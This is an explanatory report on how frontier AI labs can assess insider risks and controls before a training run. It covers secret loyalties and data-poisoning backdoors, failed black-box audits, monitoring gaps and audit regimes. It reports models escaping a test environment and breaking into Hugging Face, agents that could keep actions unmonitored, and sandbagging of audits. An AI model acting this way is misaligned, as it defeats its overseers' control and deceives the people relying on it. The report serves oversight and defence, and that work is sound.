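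Restraining the people at the top can also conflict with ordinary security. To prevent theft, a lab wants as few people as possible to have the most capable model, but Forethought worries about what happens if only a few people have it. The lab can ease the conflict by sharing knowledge of the model more widely than access to it. Hundreds of employees can know that the model exists, how well it scores and who is using it, while a few dozen can run it and fewer still can use a helpful-only version.

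Anthropic has accepted much of the conclusion in principle. For companies whose models dramatically accelerate AI research, its policy recommends controls that stop insiders from bypassing the rules on internal use, "up to and including the company's CEO". But this is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic doesn't promise to follow it alone. It does plan to log all of its own critical development work and have AI search the logs for worrying behaviour by human or AI insiders. This could detect such behaviour by an executive too, provided that the executive can't switch off the search or edit its results.

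### How a hidden loyalty could get into a model

A secret loyalty is a hidden disposition, trained into a model, to serve a particular person or group. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties*, the summary of a 2026 paper by Kwon and colleagues, sorts these loyalties by when they operate and how much freedom the model has. A model with a narrow loyalty might insert one particular bug when given a password, while one with a broad loyalty would look for opportunities in every conversation and choose its own methods. Researchers have built narrow loyalties, but it is not known whether current methods can produce broad ones.

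The closest thing to a public example is Grok 4. In July 2025, people found that it looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some politically sensitive questions. xAI said this was unintended and happened because the model had information about who made it. That may well be true, but the incident shows that a model on sale can favour one man's views without users being told.

A secretly loyal model doesn't need memory or feelings to be dangerous. It can write slightly worse security code for one company's rivals in each conversation separately. The word "loyalty" may still mislead. One reader of *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* objected that it is the wrong word for language models because they lack the continuity that people have.

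A loyalty trained into a model wouldn't appear in its code, because the model's behaviour comes from its training examples. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) describes how a security researcher known as Pliny the Liberator put malicious text in public code repositories, which the Chinese company DeepSeek then used to train its R1 model. Users could exploit that text's effect on the model to get past its safeguards. In a separate experiment, 250 malicious documents were enough to plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a trigger switches on) in models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters.

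Filtering the data helps less than one might expect. Banerjee and Aarne consider a model trained on 100 trillion tokens, which are fragments of words. The 250 documents come to about 287,000 tokens. If a filter catches 99.9% of poisoned text, an attacker needs to supply a thousand times as much, about 287 million tokens, which is still only 0.00029% of the training data. This assumes that 250 documents would also be enough for a model nearly 400 times the size of the largest one tested, and a loyalty probably needs many more examples than a simple backdoor.

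An insider has an easier job than an outsider, because she may know what the filter looks for or be able to add data after it has run. The lab's best protection is a record of everything the model learned from, which Banerjee and Aarne suggest should include:

- the source and date of each batch of data
- which model wrote any AI-generated examples
- every filter and edit applied to the data, and who approved it
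- a chain of custody for data from outside suppliers
- copies in storage that nobody can overwrite, with fingerprints to check them against

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string of characters that software computes from a file and that changes if the file does. Suppose the invented lab fingerprints its training data on 1 March and gives its auditor a copy of the list. If someone adds 60,000 conversations to the data in June, the fingerprints no longer match, and the lab can find the change and ask who made it. To hide the change, an insider would have to alter the auditor's copy of the list as well as the lab's.

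The record has to begin before the training run. If the lab starts it in July, it will preserve the 60,000 conversations as part of the original data. The lab can't easily reconstruct the record later, because training usually doesn't produce exactly the same model twice, so a rerun proves little. The lab also can't fingerprint the weights during training and look for unexpected changes, because training changes them constantly. Saving a complete snapshot at every step would take an enormous amount of storage.

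Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* (January 2026) describes three levels of protection. At the lowest, a lab only audits the finished model. At the middle level it also prevents anyone from swapping in a different model, and at the highest it also keeps a tamper-proof record of its training data. The research note is openly rough, and it offers only a guess that frontier companies were at the lowest level. At that level, an attacker could retrain a copy of the approved model and put it in the original's place without poisoning any data. A lab can check whether it is at that level before a run by having someone attempt the swap.

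### What the detection experiments found

In May 2026, Lamerton and Roger reported in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* that they had deliberately built such models and tried to catch them. They trained three sizes of Qwen-2.5, an open model, on about 60,000 invented conversations. If a user held extreme views that would benefit one particular politician, the model was supposed to encourage the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise it was supposed to behave normally. The trained models gave this encouragement in about 70% of the test conversations that called for it, and almost never for a different politician or a user without such views.

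The audits were black-box, meaning the auditors could only talk to the models. They tried direct questions, tricks such as writing the start of the model's answer, and an automated auditing agent. When they knew only that the model might have a secret loyalty, the direct questions and tricks never exposed it, and the agent couldn't reliably tell loyal models from ordinary ones. Also knowing which views triggered the behaviour didn't help. When they knew the politician's name, asking directly worked in 10% to 17% of attempts. Even auditors who knew everything had trouble, because the smallest model gave loyal-looking answers in 70% of audits before anyone had trained it to be loyal. Forethought guessed in a January note that black-box audits could probably catch a secret loyalty, which now looks too optimistic for narrow loyalties.

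Checking the training data worked better. Lamerton and Roger mixed the poisoned conversations with harmless ones and had a small AI model rate how worrying each of 100 random samples was. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven top-rated samples were poisoned. At about 3%, one of the three top-rated samples was. One poisoned sample is enough to start an investigation, but these counts are tiny, and a real attacker would dilute the poison much further. If there were 60,000 poisoned conversations among a billion documents, a random sample of 100 would contain one less than 1% of the time. A lab would have to scan all of its training data, so it would need to have kept all of it.

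The poisoned conversations were also crude, since they openly encouraged violence. Other researchers have transmitted traits through data that looks innocent. In this technique, called subliminal learning, a model with some trait writes unrelated text, and a second model trained on that text picks up the trait, provided both started from the same base model. This is a good reason to record which model wrote each example. Banerjee and Aarne know of no technique that detects this kind of poisoning.

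A complete record still helps, because investigators can go back to it when a model misbehaves or when detection methods improve. In an exercise that Anthropic researchers ran in 2025, four teams looked for a hidden objective in a model. The three that could examine the weights and training data found it, and the one that could only talk to the model didn't. The objective wasn't loyalty to a person, but the result suggests that a complete record would help investigators find a hidden loyalty too.

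The record should also cover the monitors. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites a 2026 experiment in which 32 poisoned examples were enough to plant a backdoor in a safety filter. An insider who did this could prevent detection of what the main model did later, without altering that model's training data. The proposed remedy is to give nobody, including executives, standing trust over the training process.

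### Training a model to refuse its own maker

AI systems may do things that people would refuse to do, so one safeguard is to train them to refuse too. Forethought's researchers recommend training models to follow the law and to reject requests to bypass security measures or insert secret loyalties. The second rule is needed because inserting a secret loyalty might not be illegal.

Anthropic's constitution, published in January 2026 and used to train its general-access Claude models, contains such terms. One of its few absolute rules is that Claude must never help anyone seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the military or the economy. Claude should also refuse to help with lesser illegitimate concentrations of power, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning is close to Forethought's. Power grabs have historically needed "many hands", and Anthropic wants Claude's refusal to serve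 as a check, as a soldier's might. To judge legitimacy, Claude should consider whether the process is fair, whether courts, elections or a free press can hold the power to account, and whether the people involved are acting openly.

Claude is supposed to refuse and go no further. The constitution generally gives top priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. If Claude has strong evidence that someone at Anthropic is training it without authorisation, it should stop helping, but it shouldn't lie, sabotage the work or resist being shut down. This is a reasonable compromise, since a model that fought its makers whenever it suspected a plot would be dangerous in a different way, but it leaves the executive free to look for help elsewhere.

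The executive may already have access to a model that won't refuse. The constitution covers general-access models, but labs also keep helpful-only versions built not to refuse. Someone who controls training could also remove the refusals from a copy, or divide the job into pieces that each look like ordinary research. Labs routinely ask for secrecy for commercial reasons, so a secret request is weak evidence of wrongdoing. Refusal training therefore adds little unless the lab also restricts who can retrain the model and who can use the helpful-only version.

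A model's refusal is most useful if someone other than the requester learns of it. Forethought suggests having models alert independent people when someone asks for help with a coup. Anthropic's constitution tells Claude, for now, to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation. A lab can still get some of the benefit by automatically sending a board member outside management a copy of every refusal to help with a coup. Most will be false alarms, perhaps from novelists and safety testers, but a pattern of such requests from one senior account would be worth a phone call.

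### Trusts, founders and boards

The other remedy is to give someone outside management the legal power to overrule it. When Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, Fortune reported how it had divided control. The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold company stock. On almost everything else, a company owned by the seven co-founders holds 50.1% of the vote through a single share. The founders can keep that vote even if they give away 80% of their equity, as they have pledged to do. Their control ends if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The Trust's power has no end date, although it can be amended.

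This protects Anthropic well against shareholders who want it to drop a costly safeguard. It does less to restrain the founders, one of whom is the chief executive. The Trust is the main check on them, so a self-assessment should establish who can amend the Trust's powers and whether the public would find out before an amendment took effect. The trustees also depend on management for most of what they know. Regular briefings help, and the trustees have the right to ask for an outside review, but that right helps only if they know enough to use it.

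OpenAI's board, by contrast, has tried to use its power. In November 2023 the board of the non-profit that controlled the company dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft. He returned within five days, and three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. After a restructuring in October 2025, the non-profit still appointed the company's directors and owned about a quarter of the shares, and no founder held a controlling stake.

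The directors in 2023 had the legal authority to dismiss Altman, but they had not prepared the staff, the investors or a lasting successor. The case was unusual, and outsiders still disagree about whether the dismissal was justified, but a lab that relies on its board as a check can find out before a training run whether the directors could use their power. They would need the unredacted risk report, advisers whom management didn't choose, an interim chief executive who has already agreed to serve, and some idea of what they would tell the staff afterwards.

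## Having the self-assessment checked

Directors need accurate information about the lab to judge when to use their power to stop a training run, and most of that information comes from the lab itself. Companies that score themselves tend to score too high, as American defence contractors did, so someone who didn't write the lab's account has to test it. The people closest to the work know the most about it but usually have the most to lose by reporting bad news, so a lab needs checkers with different degrees of independence, from colleagues to a government office.

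### Drills

The easiest check is to try to get past a control. For example, an engineer tries to publish an unreviewed change or copy a dummy file, and somebody records what, if anything, stopped her and how long that took.

A drill could have revealed a gap in Anthropic's biological-weapons filters, which are supposed to stop a model from helping anyone build such a weapon. Anthropic first deployed models with these filters in May 2025, but The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that they did not run on contractors' conversations until April 2026. Anyone could have exposed the gap by sending a harmless request, written to set off the filter, through the contractors' interface. The same request sent through the public product would presumably have set off the filter. A drill therefore has to follow the routes that real users take,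 which the lab can find on its access map.

One successful drill is weak evidence that an alarm works. If an alarm fails one time in ten, five drills in a row will still all succeed 59% of the time, and the lab would need 29 clean drills to be 95% confident that the failure rate was below one in ten. A filter is easy to test 29 times, because software can send a test request through every route each hour. Nobody will phone a director at 2 a.m. that many times, but even one call can show that the number on file is wrong.

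Drills also test only the controls someone thought to build. The invented lab could pass every drill and still have 60 researchers who can edit its reward system without a reviewer, because it has no control on those edits to test.

### An audit team that answers to the board

Internal auditors are employees who check whether a company's controls work, and they can also look for controls that are missing. At the invented lab, they might pick 40 of last year's access exceptions at random and find out who requested each one, who approved it and when it ended. If 25 of the 40 never ended, the board learns that many of the lab's exceptions probably stay open, which no single drill would have shown.

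Jonas Schuett argued in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2024) that labs should have an audit team that is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board, as is common in other large companies. The team could tell directors how well the lab's risk management really works, and employees could bring concerns to it. The drawbacks he gave are that audits slow people down, senior managers can capture the team, and the results depend on the auditors' ability to recognise bad practices.

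The accounting fraud at WorldCom, an American telephone company, shows why it matters whom internal auditors report to. In 2002 its internal auditors, led by Cynthia Cooper, began asking why the company had recorded billions of dollars of ordinary running costs as investments. Cooper's boss, the chief financial officer Scott Sullivan, asked her to postpone the audit. She went to the head of the board's audit committee instead, and that June the company admitted misrecording $3.8 billion. Its outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts.

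Cooper was unusually brave, and a lab shouldn't have to rely on its auditors being like her. The board's committee, rather than the chief executive, should appoint the head of audit, set her pay and decide whether to dismiss her. Auditors also need technical help, because someone trained in finance may not know everything that counts as access to the weights. The lab can lend the team an engineer for each audit, as long as she never audits her own group.

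Internal auditors share the company's assumptions, and their reports usually stay within the company. If everyone at the lab believes its monitoring catches nearly everything, the auditors may not think to question that.

### What an outsider can learn from the lab's documents

The least intrusive outside review is to let someone read what the lab has written. Anthropic published a risk report on 14 August 2026, covering its models up to 15 July. In it, the company raised its estimate of catastrophic risk from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developers didn't intend) from "very low" to "low".

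Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) bases this estimate on eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which would let them do harm unnoticed. Several others concern misalignment that Anthropic knows about or might have missed, and how likely its safeguards are to prevent a catastrophe. The last two are that Anthropic's threat modelling is sufficient and that there is little risk that someone deliberately made a model misaligned, for example by giving it a secret loyalty.

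Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed this argument for METR that October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They described their review as relatively lightweight and worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which contained material missing from the public one. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing. METR made small changes after Anthropic commented but kept all its conclusions.

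METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to be very dangerous. The reviewers gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version also led them to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Outsiders have to trust METR on this point because they can't see those examples, but Anthropic's decision not to redact the criticism is some evidence that it was fair.

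For a lab about to train a new model, METR's reason for agreeing matters more than the agreement itself. An argument that a model is too weak to do much harm doesn't carry over to the stronger model that the next training run is meant to produce. The lab will then have to rely more on its safeguards, which impressed METR least.

METR also agreed with Anthropic's conclusion but not its reasoning in May, when it reviewed the company's February report on automated research. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion based on the report's evidence alone, but other evidence, including its own tests, had since shown that the model couldn't do research unaided in key fields. METR also noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing survey answer as a "no", the kind of mistake an outside reader can catch in an afternoon. A lab should ask reviewers to grade its reasoning separately from its conclusion,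 because if the reasoning is bad, it won't help the lab notice when a correct conclusion stops being correct.

However good the reviewer, a document review covers only what the lab chose to write down, and it tends to come late. METR published its October review 97 days after the last date the report covered. A lab that wants an outside opinion before a training run has to hand over its self-assessment months ahead.

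### Assessors inside the company

Embedded assessors are outsiders who work inside a lab with roughly an employee's access to its systems, staff and documents. Charnock, Williams and colleagues made the fullest case for them in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026). Charnock and colleagues argue that AI labs need on-site inspectors, as nuclear power, banking and meat production already have, because many of the labs' risks depend on live internal systems that are hard to examine from outside.

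In the first trial, in March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal agents, and found several vulnerabilities the company didn't know about. That summer, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They couldn't query the model involved or access the infrastructure data directly. There was so much material that they used AI agents for a substantial part of the analysis, and the agents were often unreliable.

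METR and Redwood also sent one researcher each to review OpenAI's monitoring between 21 July and 11 August. They found a flaw that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. They also found a way OpenAI's coding agents might bypass security restrictions and act with their users' full permissions. Someone reading a risk report probably would not have found these flaws. OpenAI has since told the reviewers that it patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but they haven't verified this. OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary, and the reviewers could not independently disclose what OpenAI had redacted.

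Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a lab and its assessors should settle in advance, and recommend an answer to each:

| Question | Recommended answer |
|---|---|
| What do the assessors examine? | At least the monitoring of internal agents, the agents' permissions and security controls, and the alignment of the models |
| How do they get information? | The same systems, people and documents as employees who do similar work, with a stated reason for any refusal |
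| How long do they stay? | Continuously, with periodic reviews as a stopgap |
| When do they investigate? | All the time, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| On what terms? | Written rules on access, security, independence and legal protection |
| What do they publish? | A detailed report at least every quarter, noting any redaction that affects the conclusions |
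| Who hears about serious problems? | A named senior employee, then the board or a similar body, and eventually the government if nobody acts |

The minimum scope in the first row covers AI agents and models. It leaves out much of what a self-assessment has to cover, such as an executive who can overrule the head of safety or a disgruntled engineer who has a copy of the weights. Charnock and colleagues want later assessments to cover more, including the security of the weights. A lab could widen the scope sooner by letting an embedded assessor attend the meetings where managers decide about training, since she would see whether objections ever change anything. It could also count the planned start of a training run as one of the major changes that prompt an investigation.

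Anthropic announced in October that it had begun giving a METR team this kind of access. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it will show outsiders the evidence and let them publish conclusions. Six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. The team can't see customer data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and the company's practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge in public without revealing the redacted material.

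Anthropic gives other evaluators less freedom. It is planning three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, investigate one narrow topic and need the company's approval to publish. When a lab advertises an "independent evaluation", it could mean either arrangement, so readers should find out which.

METR wrote its November *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) under the better-access arrangement. It again agreed that the risk from the July models was low. But it estimated that Anthropic was by then improving its models about twice as fast as before, and so thought it plausible that the July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. In August, Anthropic had judged that they had not. The October and November reviews covered different parts of the report, so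 the extra access may not explain the sharper disagreement, but it gave METR evidence that was not in the report.

Labs worry most that embedded assessors will carry secrets to a rival. Charnock and colleagues suggest vetting assessors, supervising them, limiting what they take off site, and making them wait before they can work for a competitor. But an engineer is less likely to mention that her team skips code review if a company minder is sitting beside her. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff, and a lab could agree to that while still supervising assessors' access to its code.

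The lab also chooses its assessors, and it may not invite a harsh one back. Anthropic says that evaluators shouldn't own its shares or depend on it financially. That helps, but assessors and staff who share an office for a year can also become reluctant to embarrass each other. Bank regulators rotate their lead examiners partly for this reason, and labs could rotate their assessors too.

### Auditors without a standard

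An auditor compares a company with a written standard and signs an opinion on whether it complies. Six companies promised to hire an auditor when their executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the administration's name for AI) with President Trump on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, the AI business of SpaceX.

National Law Review describes the accord's four layers. The company needs controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both during training and after release. An internal team checks that those controls work and that problems get fixed. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board oversees both sets of findings. The one-page accord is voluntary and carries no penalties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

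*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the dates the companies agreed on in December. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and to aim to hold a meeting of the independent board committee. The agreed dates include no deadline for the auditors to finish any work.

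Under these deadlines, the companies would hire auditors up to a month before they have standards. The companies will write the standards themselves, and a newly hired auditor might help. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns about a similar conflict of interest, in which a firm audits safety controls it helped design. She argues that the accord doesn't define who is qualified to assess a lab, what independence requires or how to handle such conflicts, so two labs could keep the same promise with assessments of very different quality. Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, so stricter rules about who may audit would probably bring her firm business. But the gaps she describes are real, and National Law Review makes the same criticism. It adds that the accord doesn't require anyone to publish the results.

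Even excellent auditors would face a deeper problem. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of auditing is premature because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that anyone could cleanly verify. There is no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. When a model does well on an alignment benchmark, outsiders can't easily tell whether training has taught it only to do well on that benchmark. She would rather have companies share the evidence itself than ask the public to rely on somebody's private judgement.

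Cotra's objection applies strongly to claims about a model's goals and much less to claims about who can do what. An auditor can confirm specific claims, such as that no more than 40 accounts can read the checkpoints, that two named people approved each export, and that the lab removed every expired exception within a week, but she can't confirm that access controls are "robust". A lab can make most of its self-assessment auditable now by writing it as specific claims, without waiting for agreement on a science of alignment.

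A finding of full compliance confirms only that the lab follows its own rules. Illinois's SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit whether they comply with the law. Such an audit could catch a lab that ignores its safety framework, but it might pass one whose framework requires very little.

### What the law requires

Regulators are the furthest from the work and mostly see what companies send them, but they can compare several labs and punish a false statement, which no invited assessor can do. The main rules on internal use are California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Delaney and colleagues compare the three.

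| | What it requires on internal use | What it leaves to the company | Before or during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which are nearly identical | A published framework for managing catastrophic risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight, and regular reports on those risks | The methods, the level of acceptable risk and, within reason, the reporting schedule | No risk assessment before a run, but a review of safeguards before extensive internal use |
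| EU code of practice | A description of how the company uses the model, including to build, oversee or evaluate other models, and protection against insiders, including models that copy themselves out or commit sabotage | Whether to sign, and much of the detail | Lighter tests at points the company chooses during development, and a full assessment before sale |

Under California's law, a company counts as a frontier developer once it has started training a model with enough computing power, so a large developer needs a published framework by then. But it must review its safeguards only when it decides to deploy the model or "use it extensively internally". The law doesn't define "extensively", so a trial by a small group, like the one Anthropic ran for Mythos Preview's first 24 hours, might not qualify.

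The California definition of catastrophic risk is also narrow for a self-assessment. It covers a single incident that contributes to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, in certain ways such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or a model evading its developer's control. It doesn't clearly cover an executive who trains a model to favour his own interests. A lab could comply fully with the law without examining who makes its decisions, except where its own framework requires it. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is small compared with the cost of a frontier training run.

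Both regimes also require companies to report serious incidents. California allows 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, and the EU code allows two to 15 days depending on severity. A lab that takes seven months to notice an incident, as Anthropic did with the January break-in, will miss all of these deadlines unless they are counted from the day it finds out.

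The EU's rules come closest to requiring an assessment before training. The AI Act covers risks from developing a model as well as using it, although it doesn't specify whether purely internal use counts. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass a computing threshold, and it may well know this before training begins. The Commission can demand documents and test a model itself. But none of these laws requires a lab to show anyone a finished self-assessment, or to get permission, before it starts training.

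### Using the lab's own models as checkers

All these checkers have more material than people can read, so they use AI to review it, often the lab's own AI. In one section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of misalignment risk. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company also relied on an AI search when it first looked for break-ins by its models, and that search missed the transcripts containing the January incident.

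A missed batch of files is an ordinary mistake, but a model could also do poor work on purpose. Delaney and colleagues warn that models may sandbag, or deliberately underperform to hide their abilities. A model could hold back in the same way to undermine an audit.

An audit may find nothing because the lab is well run or because the audit was half-hearted. Before relying on a model's review, the lab can plant ten errors in a copy of the self-assessment, such as an account missing from the access map, and count how many the model finds. It can then run the test twice, calling it a safety audit the first time and a routine computer check the second, to see whether the description affects the result. If the model finds nine errors in one version and five in the other, the lab should repeat the test to check whether the difference was due to chance, and a person should redo the review in the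 meantime.

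## Deciding whether to start training, with a worked example

The people who can start the training run receive the findings of the self-assessment and anything the checkers have added. They can start the run, start it under conditions, or wait. In each case, they should sign and date a document, called the start decision, that gives their reasons.

If the lab starts under conditions, the run begins on a set date while some fixes are still due at later stages, and it pauses if the lab misses a deadline. The lab should wait if a fix has to be in place before training starts and isn't ready.

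WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that in November 2026 the company moved pretraining, the long first stage of training, for its next model from that month to January. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no security incident had prompted the delay, and that it would last longer if the company wasn't satisfied with its safety progress by January. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and has set up highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. Many of these were probably minor, but a lab that has never checked its own systems should expect to find a large number too.

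A lab that follows Anthropic's example should write down in November what conditions must be met for it to start training in January. By January, people will be impatient to begin, and a vague standard will be easy to meet.

### Sorting the findings by deadline

Few labs could fix everything before a training run, so each finding needs a deadline, either before the run, before first internal use or before release. The right deadline is the last of these points before the problem could do harm that the lab can't undo, even if the fix is slow. For example, stopping staff from copying checkpoints may be the slowest fix, but if the lab leaves it until release, someone could steal the model at any point during the run.

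The invented lab from the earlier tables might sort some of its findings like this:

| Finding | Fix it before | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 97 people can reach the checkpoints, and the official list has 40 | The run | Nobody can take back a stolen copy |
| 60 researchers can edit the reward system without a reviewer | The run | The model learns whatever the edited system rewards |
| Nobody has settled who can stop a run | The run | The lab may need the answer in the first week |
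| 70 people can open the helpful-only model, and the inventory lists four | First internal use | The new helpful-only version will be more dangerous than the old one |
| Nobody can stop executives from using the model for strategic advice | First internal use | The new model's advice could shape decisions from its first day |
| One engineer on night duty can switch off a safety filter | Release | The filter mainly guards against customers |

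Some fixes aren't needed until partway through a run, because training happens in stages. During pretraining, a language model only learns to predict text. Later, when it practises tasks, it may run code and use tools, so the lab needs a sealed environment and working monitors by then.

OpenAI had to add much of this after its models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It then reviewed each piece of work to decide whether it could safely resume. Its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it thought riskiest and hadn't covered every training run and test with tools. The expanded monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as the model use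 it covers. OpenAI said the new security standards had caused great cost and delay. A lab that decides on such measures before a run can at least budget for the extra computing power.

By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described a safety review that a model must pass before it moves from research to internal use, and another before it goes to customers. OpenAI also said it now believed the responsible approach was to train frontier models without live internet access.

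METR's *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI* also includes a check before training. It is a fill-in-the-blank template for companies whose models are behind the best. Before developing a model that it expects could automate AI research, a company following the template would need security good enough to stop leading state hackers. Before using the model internally, it would publish a plan for keeping alignment methods in step with capabilities. It would also write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence, that the model won't do things like sabotage safety research.

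Before a company trains its leading model further, the template also requires a "pre-scaleup safety case", an argument that the next increase in scale won't take the model past a dangerous threshold without the necessary protections. A third party has to approve it. If the company can't confirm within four weeks of starting its tests that its security matches the model's capabilities, it halts frontier development until it can. METR warns that these measures may not be enough for labs at the frontier. Still, the four-week rule is worth copying because the halt happens by default and doesn't depend on someone having the courage to propose it.

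### What the companies promise

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the safety frameworks of twelve companies as of December 2025. Eight had conditions for halting a model's development if dangerous capabilities emerged before the company had suitable protections. The eight were Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, G42, Microsoft and NVIDIA. The other four were Amazon, Cohere, Naver and xAI.

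Google DeepMind's entry is based on version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which defines Critical Capability Levels at which a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm without mitigation. The levels cover misuse, AI research and misalignment. For a lab assessing itself, a promise to halt once a capability emerges takes effect late, because by then at least one checkpoint has that capability and somebody may be able to copy it.

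OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) has two main levels. A model that reaches the High level needs safeguards before deployment, while one that reaches the Critical level needs them during development, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it. Fortune (2026) quotes the stronger promise that at the Critical level OpenAI will "halt further development" until it has "specified" adequate safeguards and security standards. Read literally, OpenAI could resume once it had written the standards down, before it had met them, though the separate requirement for safeguards during development should prevent that.

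In cybersecurity, a model can reach the Critical level by planning and carrying out an entirely new kind of attack on a well-defended target, given only a general goal. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, experts asked whether the company had already passed its own limit. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how, on 7 August, after tests of a different upcoming model called Astra, the company concluded that it couldn't rule out Critical capabilities.

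OpenAI then did part of what its framework seems to require. On 18 August it announced that it had paused reinforcement learning, the stage where a model practises tasks, for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it gathered more evidence that its models were aligned. But some Astra training continued under the strictest security rules. Whether this met the framework's requirement to halt development depends on whether "cannot rule out" a capability means the same as "has reached" it. A lab can avoid this ambiguity by writing its rule to apply whenever it cannot rule out the capability.

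Under the framework, OpenAI would also consider releasing a model with critical risk if another lab had already released a similar one, according to Fortune (2025). This term applies only to release, and it may not last, since Axios reports in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) that the company is rewriting the whole framework.

Until February 2026, Anthropic's promise was firmer than either of these. It had publicly committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safety and security measures kept the risk acceptable. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company had to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level.

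Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, turned part of that commitment into recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In exchange, Anthropic began publishing risk reports and a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals that it publicly grades itself on but doesn't treat as hard commitments.

No later version has restored the old promise. Version 3.1, in April, made it clearer that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should. The company now also writes that it would strongly consider doing so to improve safety. The current version, 3.4, contains three commitments that depend on rivals:

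| Situation | What Anthropic commits to | Must it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Making a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk | Yes, until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Matching or exceeding those competitors' overall reduction of risk | Yes |
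| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

"Highly capable" means that Anthropic has concluded the model crosses its threshold for automated AI research. In November the company said it had met that threshold, based on the models it expected, so these commitments may already matter.

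The two commitments leave a large gap. Anthropic has to delay if no rival is close, or if every close rival is careful. If two rivals are close and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies. That is the most likely situation, since Amodei says American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. The board and the trustees might have to approve the risk report in that case, but Anthropic wouldn't have to delay.

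The six-week postponement was therefore voluntary. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* reports that Amodei presented it and Anthropic's other new measures as experiments rather than permanent commitments. Another measure is a 14-day wait after training each new model before staff can use it for research on the capabilities of the next, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei also proposes laws that would require a wait of 60 to 90 days for much more capable models, require a risk assessment each time a frontier company starts training a model or using it internally, and let regulators block a run. If lawmakers adopted this, companies would no longer decide alone whether to start training.

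### Should a promise depend on what rivals do?

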